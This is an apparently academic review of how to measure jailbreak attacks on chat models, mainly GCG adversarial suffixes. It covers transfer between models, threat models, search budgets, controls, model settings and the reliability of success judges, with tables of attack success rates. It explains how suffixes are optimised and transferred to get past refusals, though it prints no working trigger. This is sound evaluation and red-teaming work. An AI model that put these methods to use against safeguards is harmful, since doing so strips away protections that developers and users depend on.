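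These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without becoming robust. The evidence that preference optimisation causes robustness is weaker. The closest comparison is between DistilLlama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, which share a base model and give similar refusals. But Meta trained Llama2-7B-Chat on different data, which could also explain the gap in robustness. A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of one base model on the same data, with and without preference optimisation.

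Preference optimisation does not always predict whether triggers will transfer to a model. Triggers sometimes failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference optimisation, but transferred well to GPT-3.5, which did. Xiao and colleagues later raised the success rate on Llama2-7B-Chat by improving the search, so some of that model's apparent robustness was due to the limits of GCG.

### How the two studies fit together

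Zou and colleagues found substantial transfer, and Meade and colleagues found very little. Meade and colleagues say the results don't conflict, and they reproduced some of the earlier ones. They drew random requests from AdvBench, tested on 388 held-out requests and judged success by the absence of refusal phrases, as in the earlier study. With this setup, they got success rates on four open models that were similar to those Zou and colleagues reported, and in some cases higher. With the same kind of judge, they also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

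The replication also gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as both source and target, Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 84% on new requests. Three runs of the same search by Meade and colleagues averaged 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, and their best suffix reached 59.7%.

Several differences between the studies would make transfer look better in Zou and colleagues' results than in Meade and colleagues'. Zou and colleagues tested only one of the six preference-optimised open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also used a looser test of success, the absence of refusal phrases, whereas Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, which requires harmful content. Zou and colleagues often reported the best of several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three. The main exception is that Meade and colleagues tested on the requests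 used in the search, which should have made transfer look better in their study.

In footnotes, Meade and colleagues call the search unreliable if most runs fail to produce a good trigger, and transfer inconsistent if a trigger from one source set doesn't transfer to most other models. They don't specify how high a success rate has to be to count. The suffix that Zou and colleagues found on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 29% to 47% of requests to four of the five commercial models. One could therefore call its transfer consistent across those five, but a single run can't show that the search is reliable.

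The verdict on consistency also depends on which models are tested, and a different selection could have reversed it for the same triggers. A trigger found on Vicuna-7B had to work on at least seven of the 12 other models to count as consistent. Only six of the 12 had no preference optimisation, so a trigger that worked on all six would still have counted as inconsistent unless it also worked on at least one preference-optimised model.

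The claim became more precise between the 2024 preprint and the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025). The new title no longer states a conclusion, and the abstract calls triggers "not consistently transferable" where the preprint called them "not universal". The new wording fits the evidence better. In the preprint, the researchers had already said they were claiming only that GCG doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer to preference-optimised models, not that no such triggers exist.

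### Transfer tests in 2026

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported that GCG suffixes found on Mistral-7B had a 0% success rate on Gemma models. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and added a note that the paper's empirical results "are not supported", so the 0% is not evidence for or against transfer. Mitra also appears to have optimised a separate suffix for each request, in which case the experiment did not test universal triggers.

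In September, Xiao and colleagues reported much higher rates. They optimised one suffix on 20 requests from HarmBench, tested it on 200, and scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier. They selected each suffix using only the source model and queried the targets only after the search. The table gives means over three runs for ordinary GCG and their own broader search.

| Tested on | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Broader search on Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat |
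|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.7% (source) | 78.7% (source) | 6.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 49.8% | 82.2% | 70.5% (source) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 75.0% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.0% | 93.2% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-7B-It | 5.8% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.3% | 80.5% | 49.5% |

This may not contradict Meade and colleagues, who found no consistent transfer from Llama2-7B-Chat, because Xiao and colleagues also instructed the models in every prompt to start the response with a particular opening, written to match the request. They don't report how often the models complied when given this instruction without a suffix, so the ΔASR of the suffixes is unknown, and some of the success may be due to the instruction. In the 2023 tests, a simpler version of the instruction, without any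 suffix, raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1% and succeeded almost every time on Pythia-12B, an open model.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 20 search requests were among the 200 test requests. This matters less, because at least 180 of the 200 must have been new. If all 20 were included and the suffix worked on every one, Mistral's 79.0% would drop to about 77% on the new requests.

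All the targets received the same kind of prompt, so the differences between them are still informative. Transfer was far from symmetrical. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on about half of the requests to Yi, while suffixes from Yi worked on only 6.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama suffixes worked more often on five of the seven targets than on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, so a suffix can have a higher success rate on other models than on its source model.

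A gain on one model isn't a good predictor of gains on others. The broader search raised success by 35 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 37 points on GPT-3.5, but by barely more than one point on Vicuna or Gemma.

Gemma-7B resisted the suffixes from both source models, consistent with the zero transfer Meade and colleagues found for a later version of the model. But when Xiao and colleagues combined their method with a published variant of GCG, again using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source, the success rate on Gemma-7B rose to 26.8%.

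## What must be fixed before a test is run?

Success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat vary widely, partly because testers used different requests, searches and judges. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a complete testing pipeline for jailbreaks, treats this as a general problem. If choices outside the attack can change the result, a difference in procedure can be mistaken for a difference in robustness. Testers should therefore make and record these choices before the first run, because afterwards they will already know which choice gives the more striking number.

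Researchers have shown why a test needs a stated threat model, separate requests for searching and testing, several runs, controls and fixed model settings. The advice below on using a third set of requests, matching search effort across models and adding triggers to harmless requests follows from their combined results but is not established practice.

### The threat model

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) divide a threat model for jailbreaking into the criteria for success, the range of requests the attacker cares about, and the conditions the attacker works under. Two success rates are comparable only if all three match. Otherwise, they argue, the comparison is like judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

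The conditions to fix before testing a universal trigger include the attacker's access to the model, the trigger's length and position, and whether it must read like ordinary text. Liu and colleagues specified all of these in their attack on Jev. The attacker could add up to 32 tokens at the end of a document, could not change the developer's question, and saw only the probabilities Jev returned. They measured length with one public tokeniser because an attacker could get round a word limit by leaving out the spaces.

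The length limit strongly affects the result. When Xu and colleagues lengthened triggers designed for a particular position from three words to five, the average success rate over six tasks rose from 36.0% to 49.9%. The rate for random words also rose, from 12.4% to 17.7%. A tester who allowed longer triggers on one model than on another could mistake the effect of length for a difference in robustness. Position mattered less in the same experiment. Triggers designed to work in any position averaged 29.3% with three words and 48.4% with five, so designing for a particular position added 6.7 percentage points with three words but only 1.5 with five.

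Restricting the wording of added text can also keep the correct answer from changing. Liu and colleagues banned words that named the subject of the question, but no such list could work for film reviews, since almost any addition might change a review's sentiment. They left film reviews out of their totals.

The threat model should also state that the request stays fixed. Zou and colleagues took the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and gave one researcher 30 seconds to reword each. Nearly all of them then worked. This is a useful finding about GPT-3.5, but it doesn't measure a universal trigger, because a person adapted the prompt to each request.

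### Requests for searching, choosing and testing

Most careful studies search for triggers on one set of requests and test them on another. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024), for example, searched on 25 AdvBench requests and tested on 30 others. A tester who wants to pick the best of several triggers needs a third set for that choice.

Testers can avoid inflating a trigger's success rate by choosing the trigger on one set of requests and measuring its success on another. If they use the same requests for both, the chosen trigger may have scored best partly by luck. Suppose that ten triggers would each work on 30% of all requests of a given kind. In a test on 100 requests, chance typically moves each measured rate by about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of ten independent results would average about 37%, even though that trigger's true rate is still 30%. In practice, the inflation would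 be smaller, because some requests are easier than others for every trigger.

Separate sets are of little use if they contain nearly the same requests. If a tester draws 25 search requests at random from the 520 instructions in AdvBench, the chance of including at least one of the 25 that contain the word "bomb" is

$$1 - \binom{495}{25}\Big/\binom{520}{25} \approx 0.72$$

A random test set of 100 would contain about five more, so the trigger would be tested on "new" requests that closely resemble ones used in the search.

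Two requests can have the same meaning in different words, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. A tester can find the most similar pairs with a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A person can then check those pairs and either delete one request from each or put both in the same set.

It also makes sense to hold out whole topics. A trigger found on requests about fraud and hacking may work on other requests about those topics, but that is weak evidence that it will work on requests for hate speech. In tests by Liu and colleagues, suffixes flipped 43% of new documents from the dataset used in the search, but an average of 18% across 72 pairings of a suffix with a different dataset. The results varied widely, and one suffix flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets. Each dataset also had its own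 question, so the drop reflects both new material and a new task.

The length of the test instructions should also be decided before the test is run. Meade and colleagues point out that their instructions were all similar in length, so a trigger might work less well after a longer one.

Finally, somebody has to read the requests to check whether answering them would break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in a jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On the full set of 160 requests, Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack, and a trigger can add little on requests that a model already answers.

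It is better to check the requests against a written policy and then give the same ones to every model. If the tester instead goes model by model, dropping every request that the model answers without a trigger, the models end up with different tests.

### Search budget

Papers often report the size of a search as a number of steps. Step count is a poor measure of effort for comparing models, especially models of different sizes.

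Most of GCG's computation goes into forward passes, which are the runs of the model that measure the exact loss of each candidate. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is

$$C \approx 2\,N\,T\,P$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens in each pass and $P$ is the number of passes. A search with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step makes 256,000 passes for a single request. If each pass covers 100 tokens, that comes to about $1 \times 10^{17}$ operations on a model with 2 billion parameters and $5 \times 10^{17}$ on one with 10 billion. The same number of steps costs five times as much on the larger model.

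A step can also take more computation on one model than on another of the same size. GCG adds requests as the suffix succeeds on earlier ones, and it runs every candidate on every request added so far. On a vulnerable model, the search may soon reach 25 requests and 12,800 passes per step, while on a resistant model it may stay at one request and 512 passes. If both models get the same number of steps, the resistant one can therefore get as little as 1/25 of the computation, which makes it look even more resistant.

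A shortlist of replacement tokens that is large enough for one model may be too narrow for a model with a larger vocabulary. GCG usually shortlists 256 replacements per position, which is 0.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary but only about 0.1% of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens.

With the same time limit and hardware, a search on a 13-billion-parameter model gets through roughly half as many steps as one on a 7-billion-parameter model. Meade and colleagues stopped every search after 24 hours, or earlier if the loss fell below a threshold. Their searches on several preference-optimised models produced no successes on the search requests. They argue that 24 hours is already more computation than an average attacker has. That is a reasonable defence of the limit as part of a threat model, but it doesn't show that a longer search would have failed.

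Each pass through a larger model takes more compute, so a test can't give models of different sizes both equal compute and an equal number of passes. The choice of which to match should depend on the threat model. The number of queries is the natural choice for an attacker who pays for each query to a commercial model, while compute makes more sense for an attacker who runs the model themselves.

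Whichever measure they match, testers should record the success rate at several points during the search. When Liu and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each document, most of the successes came after the first 1,000 queries, so a test with half the budget of 2,000 would have missed them. The success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. If one model's success rate has levelled off and another's is still rising, testers can't yet rank the models by their final figures.

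### Independent runs and the choice of a trigger

Because results vary so much between runs of the same search, Meade and colleagues urged other researchers to state the number of runs. Their own three runs per search are enough to reveal the variation, but too few to show how often a search finds a strong trigger.

Every completed run should count, including those that find no trigger. If a tester repeats the search until it works and reports only the success, the result reflects how many times the tester was willing to try. The tester can replace a run that stops for a technical reason, such as a hardware fault.

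Each run also produces many suffixes, and the tester needs a rule for choosing one. Liao and Sun showed that the usual choice, the suffix with the lowest loss, overlooks many successful ones. They ran one search on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested its lowest-loss suffix on 30 new requests, where it worked on 23%. They then tried the best suffix from every step of the same search, and for 83% of the requests at least one suffix worked.

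The two figures measure different things, since the second gives the attacker many attempts per request. It doesn't show that any single suffix worked on 83%. A larger test in the same paper makes the difference clearer. There the lowest-loss suffix worked on 39% of 100 requests, and at least one of 257 saved suffixes worked on 94%. Each of those 94 requests had about 30 successful suffixes, so the average suffix worked on only

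$$\frac{94 \times 30.12}{100 \times 257} \approx 11\%$$

of the requests. The lowest-loss suffix was therefore much better than a typical one, many of which came from early in the search. Loss is a useful guide to success but an unreliable one.

Liao and Sun found a reason for this. The loss averages over all the tokens of the target opening, so it can be low even while the loss on the first token stays high. The model then begins with a word such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure" and goes on to refuse.

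A sensible rule is to save the current suffix at fixed points in each run and keep the one that works on the most selection requests. The tester has to set this rule before the first run and apply it to every run. In a transfer test, the tester should choose the suffix using only the source model.

Saving the individual responses matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier ones was not detailed enough to reanalyse. If every response is saved, another researcher can apply a different judge or combine the results differently without repeating the search.

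### Controls

A control repeats the test with something other than the searched trigger. Each one addresses a different alternative explanation for a high success rate.

| Added to the request | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model would have complied anyway |
| Random tokens of equal length | Any strange text disrupts the model |
| A neutral sentence of equal length | Any extra text has this effect |
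| A plain instruction to comply | The trigger does no better than asking |
| The text from which the search started | The starting text did the work, not the search |

None of the published chat model tests discussed so far reports all five, but researchers have used each of the five in at least one study. For example, Xu and colleagues used random words, and Zou and colleagues used a plain instruction.

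Liu and colleagues began their search from a short hand-written phrase, so they used that phrase as a control. On emails, the phrase alone flipped 2 of 30 decisions, and the suffix the search produced from it flipped 14. They also tested Jev as a judge of whether an AI agent had behaved safely. Their suffixes lowered the harm score of all 30 unsafe records in each of two datasets by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 4. Neutral filler of the same length did so for at most 2 of the 30, so the wording must have caused the effect.

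Controls also need as many attempts as the attack. If a tester tries ten triggers and counts a request as broken when any of them works, the tester should apply the same rule to ten random strings and to ten sampled responses without a trigger. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, unaltered, at a setting that makes responses highly variable. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had scored 88% with about 50 attempts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges were not identical and some of the requests were harmless. Still, most of that method's apparent success might have come from repetition.

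### Settings of the target model

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. The tester should record the exact version, because developers update commercial models without renaming them. The tester should also record the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model, and whether filters screen the input or output, because a filter can block a trigger that would have worked on the model itself.

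The chat template needs particular care. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act mainly through the template tokens just before the response, so omitting or misformatting the template changes the part of the prompt that matters most to the attack. Zou and colleagues used each model's default template.

Tokenisation can cause a less visible error, because GCG searches over tokens but a user sends text. When the tester converts the trigger's tokens to text and the model tokenises that text, the result may be a different sequence. The tester should convert and retokenise the trigger before measuring success, or the result may apply to a trigger that nobody could type. In a transfer test, the target model may split the text differently again, so testers should keep the text fixed and report its length in tokens, naming the tokeniser used.

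Temperature controls how random a model's responses are. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it normally gives the same response each time. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it examines only one of the responses a user might get. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that a single sampled response is not enough to evaluate a prompt reliably, and scores several instead. Even Jev, which returns only probabilities, gave slightly different results for identical requests, so Liu and colleagues queried each test document ten times and counted it as flipped only if most of the responses were wrong.

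The effect of temperature depends on how the tester combines the responses. For Llama 2 chat models without a trigger, Chouldechova and colleagues found that a single response's chance of success stayed at about 20% across most temperature settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature. Using the same setting for every model removes some of temperature's effect on the comparison. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks and defences, checks whether earlier comparisons used shared temperature and length settings. But a shared setting may be unusual for one of the models. A short extra test with each developer's recommended settings would show whether this affects the ranking.

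Response length varies more conspicuously than any other setting. Meade and colleagues stopped responses at 64 tokens, Liao and Sun at 100, and HarmBench at 512. In 64 tokens, about 50 English words, a model might agree to a request, restate it and begin an introduction. If it would have declined or given useless advice after the cutoff, the judge could count the attack as a success when the full response would show that it failed. The opposite error could occur if a model begins with warnings and reaches the harmful content later. A reasoning model might not even finish its reasoning within 64 tokens.

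Liao and Sun chose a limit of 100 tokens because the HarmBench researchers had found similar success rates with longer responses. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, however, the same research found that measured success falls as responses get longer, and a likely reason is that judges make different errors on long and short texts. A longer limit is therefore not necessarily more accurate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that the field has no consistent standard and recommends judging the full response, up to where the model ends its turn. This is the better default because users would receive the full response.

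### Triggers for each model and triggers for all

A comparison of several models should test each model twice, once with triggers found by searching on that model and once with a fixed set of triggers from other models.

The direct arm measures how vulnerable each model is to someone who has its weights, which anyone can get for an open model. But each model is tested with different triggers, so a lower score may mean that the model is more robust or that the search worked less well on it.

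In the transfer arm, every model gets the same strings, so differences between models can't come from differences in the search. But a target related to a source model, for example through a shared base model, may look weak only because of that relationship. The tester should use source models from more than one family and leave them out of the ranking. A low score in this arm doesn't show that a model is robust, since an attacker could search on the model directly.

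Testing a model with both direct and transferred triggers also checks the direct search. If a transferred trigger works better than every trigger searched on the model itself, the direct search missed a string it could in principle have found. The direct result then understates the model's vulnerability, and the tester should extend the search before ranking the model. If the direct triggers work much better than the transferred ones, the model is vulnerable, but an attacker probably needs its weights or many queries to exploit that.

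### Ordinary performance and wrongful refusals

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. This is a practical concern, because Llama-2-7B-Chat refused many harmless requests in JailbreakBench. A robustness figure should therefore appear beside a measure of how well the model does its ordinary job. For classifiers, this can be accuracy without a trigger, which Xu and colleagues report alongside the attack success rate. For chat models, it should include how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it performs on a general task.

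Testers should also add each trigger to harmless requests. If the model answers them normally, the trigger has mainly affected its decision to refuse. If the model produces nonsense, the trigger has damaged its ability to respond at all, and a judge that looks only for refusals would count the nonsense as a successful attack.

### A sample specification

Suppose a tester wants to compare three open chat models, A, B and C, with 2, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The tester might write down the following before starting. The numbers in it are illustrative, chosen to give enough variety without making the test too large.

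| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the weights and adds one suffix of 20 tokens to a fixed request. The suffix can be gibberish. |
| Requests | 360 harmful requests, 30 in each of 12 topics, after a person has removed near-duplicates and checked each request against a written policy |
| Search set | 27 requests, 3 from each of 9 topics |
| Selection set | 63 requests, 7 from each of the same 9 topics |
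| Final test set | 270 requests: the remaining 180 from those 9 topics and all 90 from the other 3 |
| Direct arm | 10 GCG runs on each of A, B and C, giving 10 triggers per model |
| Transfer arm | 5 runs on each of two other models from different families, giving 10 triggers that go unchanged to A, B and C |
| Budget per run | 5 million forward passes, with one pass for each candidate on each request |
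| Selection rule | Save the suffix after every 500,000 passes and keep the one that works on the most selection requests on the model used for the search. Break ties by lower loss. |
| Controls | No trigger, 10 random strings of 20 tokens, one neutral sentence of 20 tokens and one plain instruction to comply |
| Model settings | Exact version, default chat template, no system prompt, no filters, temperature 0, full response up to 2,048 tokens |
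| Sampling check | 50 test requests with 5 responses each at the developer's recommended settings, without a trigger and with each direct trigger |
| Harmless requests | 120 requests, 10 per topic, without a trigger and with each direct trigger |
| Judge and main figure | The same judge for every model, checked against human labels, and the mean ΔASR over all 10 triggers in each arm |

This plan requires 40 searches. The final tests produce 12,980 responses per model, or 38,940 in total, and choosing the triggers takes another 25,200 responses. If only one search in ten finds a strong suffix, ten searches on a model have a 65% chance of finding at least one. A tester who needs to estimate the worst case would want to add more searches before adding more requests.

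The plan uses the same number of forward passes for each model, so a search on C takes five times as much compute as a search on A. The saved suffixes also allow a comparison at equal compute, based on their success on the selection requests. For prompts of similar length, 5 million passes on A take about the same compute as 2.5 million on B or 1 million on C. If A looks weaker than C at equal compute but not at equal passes, its apparent weakness comes from needing less compute per pass.

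## How is it decided that a trigger succeeded?

For some tasks, a program can decide whether a trigger worked by comparing two strings. Wallace and colleagues did this when they checked for a target label or an exact answer span. The count can be wrong, but anyone who applies the same rule to the same outputs gets the same count.

No such rule exists for chat models, because a model can comply with a request or decline it in countless ways. Some responses fall in between, such as one that agrees to help but offers only general advice. A judge has to assess each response, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses it counts as successes. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a language model with a written rubric, or a person.

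### Refusal phrases

The simplest method counts an attack as successful if the response contains nothing from a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". It takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases, and it counts off-topic responses as successes.

Tan and colleagues scored their GCG attacks with both a phrase list and GPT-4o. On AdvBench requests, the success rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase list and 62.6% by GPT-4o. Against Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% by the phrase list and 39.9% by GPT-4o. The gap varies, so a tester can't correct a phrase-list score by subtracting 30 points. For Llama-3.2-1B, the gap was 29 points on AdvBench and 17 points on requests for harmful code.

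Phrase matching failed altogether on GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely used stock refusal phrases in its written reasoning. The 2025 paper *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* avoids this problem by giving its judge only the prompt and the final answer. That makes sense if users never see the reasoning, but if they do, harmful content there should count too.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Llama-Guard, which Meade and colleagues used, is one example. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) groups it with moderation tools that estimate whether a text contains harmful content. A tester wants to know whether the response fulfils the harmful request, which is a slightly different question. An abusive response may not answer the request, and a dangerous answer may have a calm, neutral tone.

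HarmBench's classifier tests more directly whether the attacker's goal was met. It takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response as input, and classifies whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

Classifiers can fail badly on text unlike their training examples. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that flagged responses containing only a marker for unknown text or for the end of a response, so its developers had to filter those responses out.

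### Graded rubrics

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that a judge should measure how much a response would help the attacker. Their StrongREJECT rubric asks a language model whether the response refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

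where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A refusal always scores 0.

The tester has to choose a threshold to get an ASR from these scores. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who used a small classifier trained on the rubric's scores, treated anything between 0.35 and their success threshold of 0.65 as borderline. A score of 0.625 would fall in that range, though it counts as a success with the threshold of 0.5 that other researchers use.

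Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human raters. Five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers took the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

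| Judge | Bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

The negative correlation for refusal phrases means that jailbreaks that scored higher on that measure tended to get lower ratings from people. The moderation tool's small average error is misleading, because people scored most responses 0 and the tool seldom flagged those. On responses that people considered at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.761.

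Souly and colleagues designed both the rubric and the labellers' instructions, which may have favoured StrongREJECT. The HarmBench classifier came from another group and did almost as well, so the advantage of both over phrase matching is better supported than the small differences between the best three judges.

### Text that neither refuses nor helps

A trigger can also make a model produce incoherent text, since GCG optimises only the opening of the response. A phrase list counts such text as a success, while StrongREJECT should give it 0 because it contains nothing specific or convincing.

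Souly and colleagues found evidence that jailbreaks in general reduce a model's abilities. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin complies even without a jailbreak, so a lower StrongREJECT score reflects a worse answer, not a refusal. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

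Because a single success rate hides this kind of damage, testers should count refusals, answers and incoherent responses separately.

### Human review

People can recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure that a classifier would miss, but human labelling is expensive. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have 1,361 responses labelled, or about $1.84 each. At that price, labelling all 38,940 final test responses in the three-model specification above would cost about $72,000.

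Human labels also depend on the instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, told its labellers to assess whether the model was trying to comply, even if the content was wrong. Malicious code that wouldn't run could therefore count as harmful, but it might count as a failed attack under a definition based on usefulness. Two judges who disagree may both be applying their own definitions correctly, so the tester has to write the definition before labelling starts.

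People disagree even when they share instructions. In one dataset that Mu used, three people labelled each response as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### One attack and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They judged the responses with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows the success rate without an attack, the rate with GCG, and the difference in percentage points (ΔASR).

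| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 30% → 90% (+60) | 4% → 36% (+32) | 24% → 34% (+10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% → 74% (+66) | 0% → 24% (+24) | 0% → 28% (+28) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% → 34% (+34) | 0% → 4% (+4) | 0% → 18% (+18) |

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the judge's influence, because the baseline depends on the judge too. On Vicuna, the classifier counted 18 successes in 50 for GCG and the rubric counted 17, but without an attack they counted 2 and 12. The ΔASR is therefore about three times as large with the classifier as with the rubric.

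The choice of judge also changes which model GCG appears to affect most. Vicuna has the largest ΔASR with the classifier and the smallest with the rubric. However, the rubric's 10-point difference amounts to only five requests and could easily be chance.

Phrase matching did worst on attacks that translate the request into a less common language. Across the three models, the phrase list counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while the rubric counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

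Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they optimised one GCG suffix for all requests or one for each. Their description, "one final response per suffix for every goal", could mean either, so the results are evidence about judges but not about how universal a suffix can be.

The researchers also caution that the attacks had unequal budgets, that they had no reference labels to show which judge was right, and that they ran no significance tests. The unequal budgets matter for comparing attacks but much less for the GCG figures here, since every judge assessed one response per request. The missing labels are a bigger problem. The only human estimate of a success rate came from an informal review in a separate repeated-sampling experiment. That estimate was about 42%, compared with 50% under the rubric.

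Qwen3-30B also probably gave nearly every response either no marks or full marks, which is odd for a rubric and made it work much like a yes-or-no question. For GCG on Vicuna, the mean score was 0.3275 and the success rate was 34%, and the two figures are similarly close for the other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues say the code for rescaling the scores still needs checking.

### How reliable are the judges?

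Recent audits of judges have produced very different results. Mu tested six judges on 400 labelled responses from five attacks, including GCG. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. The same research group produced JADES and this dataset, which may have helped JADES, but it also did best on another group's dataset.

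Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the other dataset were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but 35% of the responses it labeled as successes were failures. Mu doesn't report separate figures for GCG.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audited four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against 6,642 human labels and concluded that they performed only slightly better than chance on average. The attacks included GCG and a version of it that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.

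Much of the contrast probably comes from how the audit chose its responses. Its labellers saw only responses that StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and every harmless response in the set was one that this classifier had misclassified. The result shows that judges do badly on hard cases, but it doesn't estimate their error rate over all responses.

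The paper reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses were harmful and gives this share as 78%, but it is actually 22%. The percentages are probably the mistake, because the paper also reports that the number of responses fell at each step from the least harmful rating to the most harmful. That couldn't happen if 78% of the responses had one of the three most harmful of the five ratings.

If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged, even though it did well in its creators' own test. These findings can both be true if harmful responses were rare in the audit. One attack there made up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which presumably failed. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and that a judge flags 90% of those and 3% of the rest. It then flags 90 harmful responses and 297 harmless ones, so only 23% of its positive verdicts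 are right.

An attacker's optimised text can also mislead a judge directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimised attacks with long suffixes can substantially inflate a judge's scores. Showing the judge the original request without the trigger is a sensible precaution. If the search uses a judge, the final test should use a different one, because the search may find responses that exploit the first judge's mistakes.

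### Correcting for a judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true success rate. Let $r$ be the true rate and $q$ the rate the judge reports. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

$$q = r \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - r) \cdot \text{FPR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

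*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 marks 34% of responses as successes. The true rate is (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.20. In 1,000 responses, the judge would correctly mark 180 of the 200 real successes and wrongly mark 160 of the 800 failures, for a total of 340.

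The formula works only if the judge is better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It gives a negative answer if the reported rate is below the FPR, which may mean that the error rates don't fit the responses. A reported rate of zero is especially hard to interpret, because the judge may have missed every success. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

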